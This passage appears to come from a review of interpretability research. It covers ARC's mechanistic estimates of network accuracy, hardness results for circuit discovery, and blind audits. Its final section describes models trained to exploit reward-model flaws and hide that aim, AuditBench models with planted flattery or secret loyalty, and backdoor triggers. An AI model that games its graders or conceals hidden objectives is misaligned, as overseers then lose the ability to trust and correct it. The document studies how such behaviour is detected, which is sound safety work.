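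The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on AI alignment, supported this work but doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof must bound every interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour. It is also very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is what we would expect if we treated the digits as random.

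ARC wants to allow that kind of guess. Its researchers assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and then they revise their estimate. For the network that finds the largest number, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But an undiscovered relationship could make the estimate wrong.

### An explanation as an estimate of performance

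In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* defined an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's performance on the measure it was trained to optimise. "Mechanistic" means that the estimate comes from reasoning about the model's structure, not from running the model on examples and assuming that other inputs will give similar results.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's output averages 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate counts those 100 inputs as 1s and leaves the rest at 0, so it stays near 0 until someone finds out why the network outputs 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though its researchers say they seldom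 disagree about particular cases.

By this standard, most of the evidence for the circuits in GPT-2 small and Claude doesn't count as explanation, because a faithfulness score is an average over sampled prompts. The definition also avoids arguments about which kind of ablation to use, because the researcher has to work out the right number from the weights, without ablation.

It is easy to make a poor mechanistic estimate. For example, if a network chooses among ten options, someone who knows nothing else about it can estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore has two ways to judge the quality of an estimate.

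One way to judge the estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat, because running a network a few thousand times gives its accuracy to within about a percentage point.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising the model's performance remains once we have the explanation. An event with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10. The formula is

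total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term penalises the explanation for every fact about the model that could have turned out otherwise, and the second penalises it for whatever it fails to predict.

ARC demonstrates this on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases:

| Explanation | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total (bits) |
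|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is matched by an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One of the two must be TRUE, so their OR is always TRUE. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates saves almost nothing at first, because the pattern takes 15 bits to state, but the final explanation depends on it.

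ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, also in bits. A low total isn't enough by itself, because another explanation might have a lower one. If training had to pick out a one-in-a-million set of weights, that is about 20 bits of selection, and an explanation with a total no higher than this counts as full understanding. By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a model that has memorised facts if nothing shorter accounts for the model's performance.

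### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and must report the position of the second-largest. The network keeps a list of neuron values h, which starts at zero, and updates it for each number x:

new h = ReLU(W_hh × old h + W_hi × x)

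After the last number, the model multiplies h by a third table of weights, W_oh, to get a score for each position. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the "second-largest" is the smaller one. ARC wrote a version by hand that is easy to follow and always right. After it reads both numbers, one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, and ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. If the first neuron is active, x₁ is larger and the answer is position 0. If the second is active, the answer is position 1.

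The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. To compare its two scores, subtract the score for position 0 from the score for position 1. Because ReLU only ever switches a neuron on or off, the difference takes a simple form:

difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Here a₀ and a₁ are positive, and their values depend on which neurons are active. If we plot x₀ against x₁, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of them, only one neuron is active at the end, and the network is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two wedges lie around the diagonal x₀ = x₁. Both neurons are active there, and the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal.

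ARC counts the cost of the explanation like this:

| Fact checked in the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the 4 outer wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 wedges on the diagonal | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

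Each of the first 18 facts answers a yes-or-no question, so it counts as one bit. Two numbers would agree to 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) by chance only about once in 2,048 tries, so each agreement counts as 11 bits. Everything else follows by algebra and adds no bits.

The error rate also follows from the last row. In the wedges on the diagonal, the network changes its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ when it should change along x₀ = x₁. A difference in slope of 1 part in 2,048 turns the line by half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens in both wedges, so the network is wrong over a total angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about

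1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

ARC's estimate is very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. The estimate took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC thinks training plausibly did 40 bits of selection, since reaching such high accuracy probably required making a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. But its researchers did not measure this, and they call themselves "relatively comfortable" claiming full understanding.

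### Why checking every case stops working

ARC's analysis was close to brute force, because it went through the wedges one at a time. Each of the two neurons is either on or off at each of two steps, which gives 16 possible combinations, and only six occur. A network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers has 160 of these on-or-off states and up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Many of those can never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

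If checking each region takes even one bit, the explanation soon needs more bits than the weights take up in memory. Training can't have put more bits into the model than the weights can hold, so an explanation that long fails the test for full understanding. Checking it would also take far longer than sampling.

The next network ARC studied has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, where several regions behave in nearly the same way, so one calculation can cover them all. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that are roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand this network fully, but are less sure than for the smaller one. It is the largest model in the collection for which they make this claim.

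### Five neurons out of sixteen

The network with 16 neurons has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features, as other interpretability researchers would. After rescaling, five neurons turned out to depend almost entirely on one another, and ARC worked out roughly what each one holds. The right-hand column applies these descriptions to a network that has just read 5, 9 and 2:

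| Neuron | What it holds, approximately | After 5, 9, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 9 |
| 4 | How far the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 7 |
| 6 | The same, but leaving out the second-latest number | 3 |
| 1 | The same, but leaving out the third-latest number | 7 |

(Neurons 2 and 4 start from zero, so a run of negative numbers counts as a maximum of zero.)

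The last two neurons are the interesting ones. Leaving one number out of a list changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the maximum. In the example, leaving out the 9 lowers the value from 7 to 3, while leaving out the 5 changes nothing. The network can therefore identify 9 as the largest number and determine that the second-largest is 4 smaller.

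ARC extended this idea to a network built by hand, which has a "leave one out" feature for each of the ten positions and is 99% accurate. The handmade network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained one can't be a copy of it. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to anything in the handmade version. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, with no small group that a researcher could study separately. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the errors grow as those neurons feed into more complicated ones.

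The trained network also makes more errors, nearly five in 100 compared with one in 100 for the handmade network. The handmade network is therefore an incomplete explanation of the trained one, because it lacks whatever causes the extra errors. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 small that reproduced almost all of the model's correct answers failed to reproduce most of its mistakes.

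This result is sobering for anyone who hopes to explain a large language model completely. The network has fewer parameters than a single neuron in many language models, and those models do its task easily. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are much larger, but their circuits haven't been tested this way.

ARC has made the 432-parameter network a public challenge. The task is to estimate the network's accuracy mechanistically, at least as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so three million multiplications allow about 1,000 sampled runs, which typically give an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. Because a method might produce the true figure of 95.3% by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and checking the method's average squared error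 over all the altered networks.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that such a method always exists. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture, and ARC states it roughly as follows. For every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than some fixed multiple of the weights themselves. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator must:

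- take no more time, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network;
- have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what that many random runs would give;
- be mechanistic.

For example, when ε is 0.1, the estimator can take as long as about 100 runs and must be as accurate as the average of 100 samples.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context, which isn't known when the explanation is written. On average over random contexts, the estimator must do as well as sampling. Someone who understands a network should be able to answer many questions about it, and the explanation doesn't have room to list all the answers in advance.

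The conjecture rests on the idea that any quantity worth estimating is a mixture of structure and chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a naive estimate would be 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference has a cause, such as two gates that share an input, the explanation can include it. If only ten of the input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, the difference has no cause. But the explanation can list those ten bits, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations directly, which takes less work than sampling. Choosing inputs at random should not help in either case.

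An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training does. Building it during training matters because some structure, such as a deliberately hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may be impossible to find efficiently in the finished weights.

### Networks with random weights

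ARC's clearest success so far is on networks that have learned nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and random inputs. Their method never runs an input through the network. It keeps a summary of how the activations at each layer are distributed:

1. Start with the inputs, which follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread.
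2. At each layer, use the weights to calculate how the means, and the correlations between neurons, change.
3. Approximate the effect of the ReLU with polynomials, and update the summary.
4. After the last layer, report the mean.

The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a better answer if the network is wide enough.

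The networks had 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had an error around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues proved that, at any fixed depth and for polynomial activation functions, the method outperforms sampling if the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. They don't know whether anything can match sampling as networks get deeper.

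The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Drawing that many samples would almost always produce no cases of such an event.

ARC has since opened a contest to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest began with random networks of eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own method had trouble. Entrants may use any approach, including sampling.

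A random network has learned nothing, so these results don't yet explain any learned algorithm. ARC plans to start from the random weights and adapt the estimate at each step of training. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights.

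ARC's researchers are working on the problem of finding structure in a trained network and using it to improve an estimate. In June 2026 one of them wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says it is very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

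In the discussion below that post, ARC's side said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that they had already done it and had calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019. Their code is private, so others can't check the calculation. According to the AI-written summary they posted, this figure matches a sampled one to six decimal places with no remainder. That is odd because a sampled figure contains random error, so an independent calculation would normally differ slightly. The method may instead sort the errors found in a sample into categories, which would be informative but wouldn't meet ARC's challenge.

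### Whether the standard is too strict

Partial explanations that fail ARC's tests can still be useful. Wang and colleagues used their incomplete circuit to design sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and Gao and colleagues predicted which nested lists would confuse their model, although neither team could have derived its model's accuracy from the weights. ARC also learned enough from five neurons in the 432-parameter network to build a more accurate network by hand. A standard that counts these explanations as failures seems to leave out much of what people want from an explanation.

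ARC has already moved some way towards this view. Its researchers now focus more on matching sampling than on full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting, which they consider harder. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says it was always confusing why an explanation needed to meet a requirement stated in bits. Matching sampling ties the requirement to a use, and he asks what an explanation is good for if it can't match sampling.

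He wants to use this to predict rare disasters. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains strong enough evidence that the year is 2032. Testers might never write such a document, and a billion ordinary test runs could miss the behaviour. If a method could show from the weights that three unlikely conditions would together cause a catastrophe, it could estimate the danger without ever producing an example. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect that, whereas estimating each condition separately would take about three million.

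This is a good reason to want a strict standard when asking whether a model will ever do something terrible, because a partial explanation might omit the part that matters. It is a weaker reason when asking why a model made a particular mistake, or how to change its tone. The advantage over testing is also still mostly unproven for trained models. In Hilton's own experiments on transformers with one to four layers, methods that used the model's internal activations were better than plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce them.

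ARC's standard is also more lenient than most in that it doesn't require a person to be able to understand the explanation. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as big and unreadable as the network itself, with an algorithm to read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not call that an explanation. In the discussion of Christiano's post, ARC's side said that an explanation of a chess program should let someone predict how often the program wins, using less computation than playing the games, but would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person. If the program stopped trying in certain positions, the output would show a lower chance of winning but not the reason for it.

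## Theoretical results on what can be explained in general

ARC's difficulty with a 432-parameter network may only mean that researchers need better methods. But there are theoretical reasons to think that explaining any behaviour of any model is a different kind of problem from explaining a single case. Some of these reasons apply to single cases too, and others apply only when someone wants a guarantee about everything a model might do.

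### A complete record of the computation

Any output of any network can be correctly explained by listing every number the network computed to produce it, along with the operations that produced those numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. For GPT-2 small, the trace would list roughly a hundred million multiplications for each token, and it would not explain the network's output for any other prompt.

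The trace is correct but far too long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a useful explanation to grow more slowly than the number of parameters, and not to grow at all with the number of inputs it covers. They conjecture that such explanations exist, but their existence wouldn't imply that anyone can find them efficiently.

They also argue that no algorithm could find the best explanation for every model, every set of inputs and every purpose, partly because any search has to assume something about the structure it is looking for. But nobody needs the best explanation for every purpose, and language models learn from similar text by similar methods, so one set of assumptions might work for most of them.

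A more serious possibility is that models use concepts that affect their behaviour but that no person could understand, even with a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, but offer no evidence on whether models use them. The case studies can't settle this either, because researchers mostly chose behaviours they expected to understand.

### Criteria for a good explanation

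If many explanations are possible, researchers need grounds for preferring one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from several traditions in the philosophy of science. These are the main ones:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the data it was based on probable |
| Precision | It rules out many things that might have happened |
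| Unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem separate |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | It fits new data that its authors hadn't seen |
| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong |
| Hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
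| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be falsifiable and to give a step-by-step causal account. When choosing between valid explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit was fruitful because it led them to predict that their model would misread long nested lists.

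The three versions of simplicity can give different results. Counting parts treats an attention head and a single neuron as one part each, although the head is far more complicated.

"Hard to vary" has a precise definition. An explanation E meets it if no small edit raises the score

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Suppose an explanation takes 60 bits to state and gives the observed data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −100 − 60 = −160. A researcher then finds some failures and adds an exception to cover them. The exception raises the probability to 2⁻⁹⁵, a gain of 5 bits, but takes 12 bits to state, so the score falls to −95 − 72 = −167. ARC's surprise accounting adds up similar quantities with the opposite sign.

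Of these criteria, current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general principles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising because such proofs take many of the criteria into account. But the criteria only help researchers compare explanations they already have.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can find its smallest circuit by trying them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a faster method could always find the smallest circuit. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated individual neurons as the parts of a circuit. They call a circuit sufficient if, running alone, it gives the same output as the full network.

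They proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case of them in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. In the table, "easy" means such an algorithm exists.

| Task | For listed inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Easy | Unknown |
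| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Easy | Unknown |
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | Hard | Harder |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that produces a chosen output when patched | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
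| Check that removing any few neurons from a chosen set changes nothing | Hard, but manageable for a small set | Hard, but manageable for a small set and few input neurons |

The third row comes closest to comparing a single case with the general problem. We can check a circuit proposed for one input by running it, but checking a circuit proposed for every input is hard because it might fail on any of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit of limited size that works for every input belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than finding one for a single input. They say this partly explains why circuits can look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere.

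Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the number of layers is limited. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest in size as a researcher likes. Allowing the algorithm to be wrong occasionally doesn't help either.

The second row shows what a researcher can find with a less demanding goal. The researcher removes neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, then restores the last one removed. The resulting set of neurons is sufficient to produce the original output, but would not be without the restored neuron. This takes at most one run of the model per neuron, but many of the other neurons in the set may be unnecessary.

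Removing every unnecessary neuron from a circuit is hard, because a search that tests neurons one at a time would keep two unnecessary neurons that cancel each other out. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, the algorithm that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, is well suited to finding circuits that may still contain unnecessary neurons, but is unlikely to find circuits with none. That would explain why some published circuits still work after researchers remove a fifth of their connections.

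#### What the hardness results leave open

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and trained networks may have helpful structure that those cases lack. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That could also mean that the methods are poor.

Practical methods also exist for some NP-hard problems. Researchers could translate several of the tasks for listed inputs into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs solve reasonably well in practice. The same translation isn't available for finding a circuit that is sufficient for every input. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether the problem becomes easier if the circuit's output only has to be close to the network's.

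*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness results are compatible with such guarantees, but they imply that no method can be fast on every network and also guarantee the smallest circuit, unless P = NP.

Most of the hardness results apply to a single behaviour on a single input, so they can't by themselves show that the general problem is different. Wang and colleagues learned a lot about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects without showing that their circuit was the smallest. The hardness results are a bigger problem for anyone who needs a circuit to hold on untested inputs.

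### Different explanations that pass the same tests

An explanation of a network describes an algorithm and identifies where in the network it runs. Both can be ambiguous, even in a network small enough to check completely. Take an invented network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and reports whether they differ. It has four hidden neurons:

- Neuron 1 is active if at least one input is 1.
- Neuron 2 is active if both inputs are 1.
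- Neuron 3 is active if only the first input is 1.
- Neuron 4 is active if only the second input is 1.

Each active neuron has the value 1, and the network answers "different" if

neuron 1 − neuron 2 + neuron 3 + neuron 4 > ½

There are 15 ways to keep one or more of these neurons and set the rest to zero. Six of them give the right answer on all four possible inputs. Two of the six fail if any one of their neurons is removed. One uses neurons 1 and 2 to compute "at least one, but not both", and the other uses neurons 3 and 4 to compute "only the first, or only the second". These two circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms, yet both are perfectly faithful.

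A completeness test would help here. Removing neurons 1 and 2 from the full network leaves its answers unchanged, which shows that the circuit made of those two neurons is incomplete. But even when researchers agree on the location, the explanation can be ambiguous in another way. Suppose a different network has one neuron that adds the two inputs and another that is active only when the sum is 1. One researcher might say the network checks whether the sum is odd, and another that it checks whether the sum is exactly 1. Both explanations predict every activation on every input. They differ only for a sum of 3, which never occurs.

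Disagreements like this have occurred in research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid. The model had learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Jaburi and others later set out to unify the two accounts, so a disagreement may also mean that both explanations are incomplete. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports the same problem in language models, where different ways of analysing a model can give different circuits for the same behaviour, and suggests that this may be the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

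Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless believe that each network has a unique correct explanation. They borrow the argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if a badly wrong theory succeeded. By this argument, an explanation is probably close to the truth if it accurately predicts the activations at every layer and what happens when researchers change them. This is a good reason to trust such an explanation over one that only matches the network's final answers. But it doesn't show that only one explanation can pass these tests, since both explanations of the network that adds its inputs pass them.

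Researchers may not need a unique explanation. If two explanations make the same predictions about every input and every intervention that matters to someone, that person can use either. "Odd" and "exactly 1" are interchangeable for a network with two inputs, but not for guessing how a similar network handles three. In the network with four hidden neurons, removing only neurons 1 and 2 would not disable the comparison, even though those neurons pass the faithfulness test. Approximate equivalence is therefore enough only if the tests cover the uses people have in mind.

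### Showing that a model never does something

One well-tested example can show that a model plans a rhyme, whatever the rest of the model does, but showing that a model never deceives its users requires ruling out deception by every part of the model on every input.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this problem also affects explanations on demand, which are meant to require studying only the parts of a model relevant to one question. To be certain of the answer, a person must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change it, which means dealing with the whole model.

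High average accuracy doesn't solve this. If researchers labelled a million features and 99.99% of the labels were right, 100 would still be wrong, and the researchers wouldn't know which. Testing the model's behaviour has a similar weakness. There are too many possible inputs to cover individually, so an account based on behaviour must either leave some out or treat many as alike, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out.

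We can sometimes prove that a model won't do something without explaining all of it. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points and the unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 6. Then those parts can't change the answer, whatever they compute. Gross and colleagues' proofs about small networks rely on such limits. A claim can also follow from the information a model lacks. If a model never receives its users' names or anything that depends on them, its answers can't depend on their names. But in a large network, the unexplained parts are usually too numerous and too influential for simple limits to help, and a claim such as "never deceives" doesn't follow from the model lacking one piece of information.

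Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether a model might have a valid explanation for each small region of its inputs but no single explanation for all of them. ARC's smallest network is a mild example, because it follows a slightly different rule in each of six wedge-shaped regions. Six rules are still a usable explanation, but with billions of regions, someone would have to show that the rules cover every input and have no hidden exceptions.

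This argument does distinguish general explanation from a collection of case studies, but only for someone who wants a guarantee.

### The amount of detail

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible in practice to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. A terabyte could hold the text of about a million books, so an explanation a thousand times shorter than the model would still fill a thousand books. The article also points out that people can't describe exactly how they make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning follows steps a person could understand.

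Much of this detail may be stored facts rather than methods, so we might be able to explain how a model recalls a capital city without listing every capital. A complete description of a large model has too much detail for one person to hold in mind, but they can still look up the parts behind one behaviour, unless they need a guarantee that nothing else interferes.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to this kind of pessimism by comparing AI with biology. It argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up. The comparison is a better reason to expect progress than to expect complete explanations. Biologists have explained many processes without a complete account of any animal, and people designed the training procedure but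 not the algorithms that networks learn.

The description "closed" also fits an AI agent poorly. An agent typically chooses its words partly at random, uses tools, reads the results and may continue for a very long time. With 235 active features per token, as in Anthropic's study of Haiku, a 100,000-token run would produce 23.5 million feature activations to consider, and another run from the same instructions could go differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a feature inside the network might be little more than a pointer to something stored or computed elsewhere. Groups of agents may also behave in ways that are hard to see in any one member, as markets and flocks of birds do.

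*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an agent interacting with its surroundings is plausibly "computationally irreducible", meaning no shortcut predicts its behaviour faster than running it. If so, knowing the network's inner workings would add little to testing. The post doesn't prove that agents are irreducible, and it allows that rougher models might still make reliable predictions. ARC's work on random networks shows that a shortcut can predict average behaviour, at least in shallow networks much simpler than an agent.

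### Whether later explanations get cheaper

The argument from detail would be much weaker if the same few mechanisms kept recurring. Gao expects that researchers who understand small models rigorously might find recurring motifs and use them to make their methods more efficient. He thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

The possible saving is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Suppose each explanation takes 500 bits when written from scratch. A shared library of motifs takes 10,000 bits, and with its help each explanation needs only 150 more:

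| Behaviours explained | Separately | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 11,500 |
| 29 | 14,500 | 14,350 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Building the library saves a lot of effort if it is used to explain many behaviours, but wastes effort if it is used for only a few. In this case, the effort spent on the first few explanations would make the rest seem harder than they are. The library would save even more effort if universality holds and one library serves many models.

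There is some evidence that parts such as induction heads recur. But induction heads have an unusual function in the indirect-object circuit, so a researcher who took the standard description from a library would still have to check it. Khadka's pruning policy and Chen and colleagues' translated dictionaries both benefited from earlier work, but only in finding or training the parts. Neither result shows that it became easier to work out what the parts do or to test the explanation.

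A convincing study would draw behaviours at random, explain them one after another to a fixed standard, and record the time, computation and length that each explanation required, including the failures. A second team would explain the same behaviours without the library, because practice alone might also reduce the effort required. Any reduction due to the library would also need to hold for unfamiliar kinds of behaviour and for models that weren't used to build it. If the hundredth circuit still took a day to interpret by hand, as Gao and colleagues' circuits of similar size did, the recurring motifs wouldn't be saving any work.

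## Blind audits and investigations of deployed models

Letting someone else choose the behaviour can keep researchers from testing their methods only on easy ones. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second group has to discover the behaviour and its cause. Developers face a similar problem when a model they have built does something unexpected. Both tasks require less than finding a circuit, because an investigator can identify a behaviour and its cause without working out how the network computes the behaviour.

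### A model trained to exploit its graders

Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The chat model can learn to exploit flaws in those scores. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such flaws as a general aim and to hide that aim.

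The model was trained in two stages, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reports a later audit of the model. It first learned from synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on the other five, which it knew only from the documents, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

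Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams could also read the documents that described the objective, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained without the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was therefore mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

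### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

An audit of one model can't establish how often a method succeeds. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering its users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. Researchers can compare sets of tools by how often an AI agent using each set identifies the planted behaviour.

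The agent did best with tools that need only the suspect model's inputs and outputs, especially those that used other language models to write varied prompts for it. Interpretability tools sometimes helped too. The comparison tests the agent along with its tools, so a tool that reads activations accurately can still do badly if the agent doesn't know how to use the readings.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing even harder. Success rates on this benchmark therefore partly depend on the training methods its designers used.

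Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the models before testing a new auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, and the new method worked on all of them. However, the screening had removed the models with faint or unreliable behaviour, which are probably the hardest to audit.

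In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap took a different approach and compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the model before finetuning. They looked for the neurons behind three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors, in which a particular cue triggers the behaviour;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general;
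- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text doesn't mention the trait.

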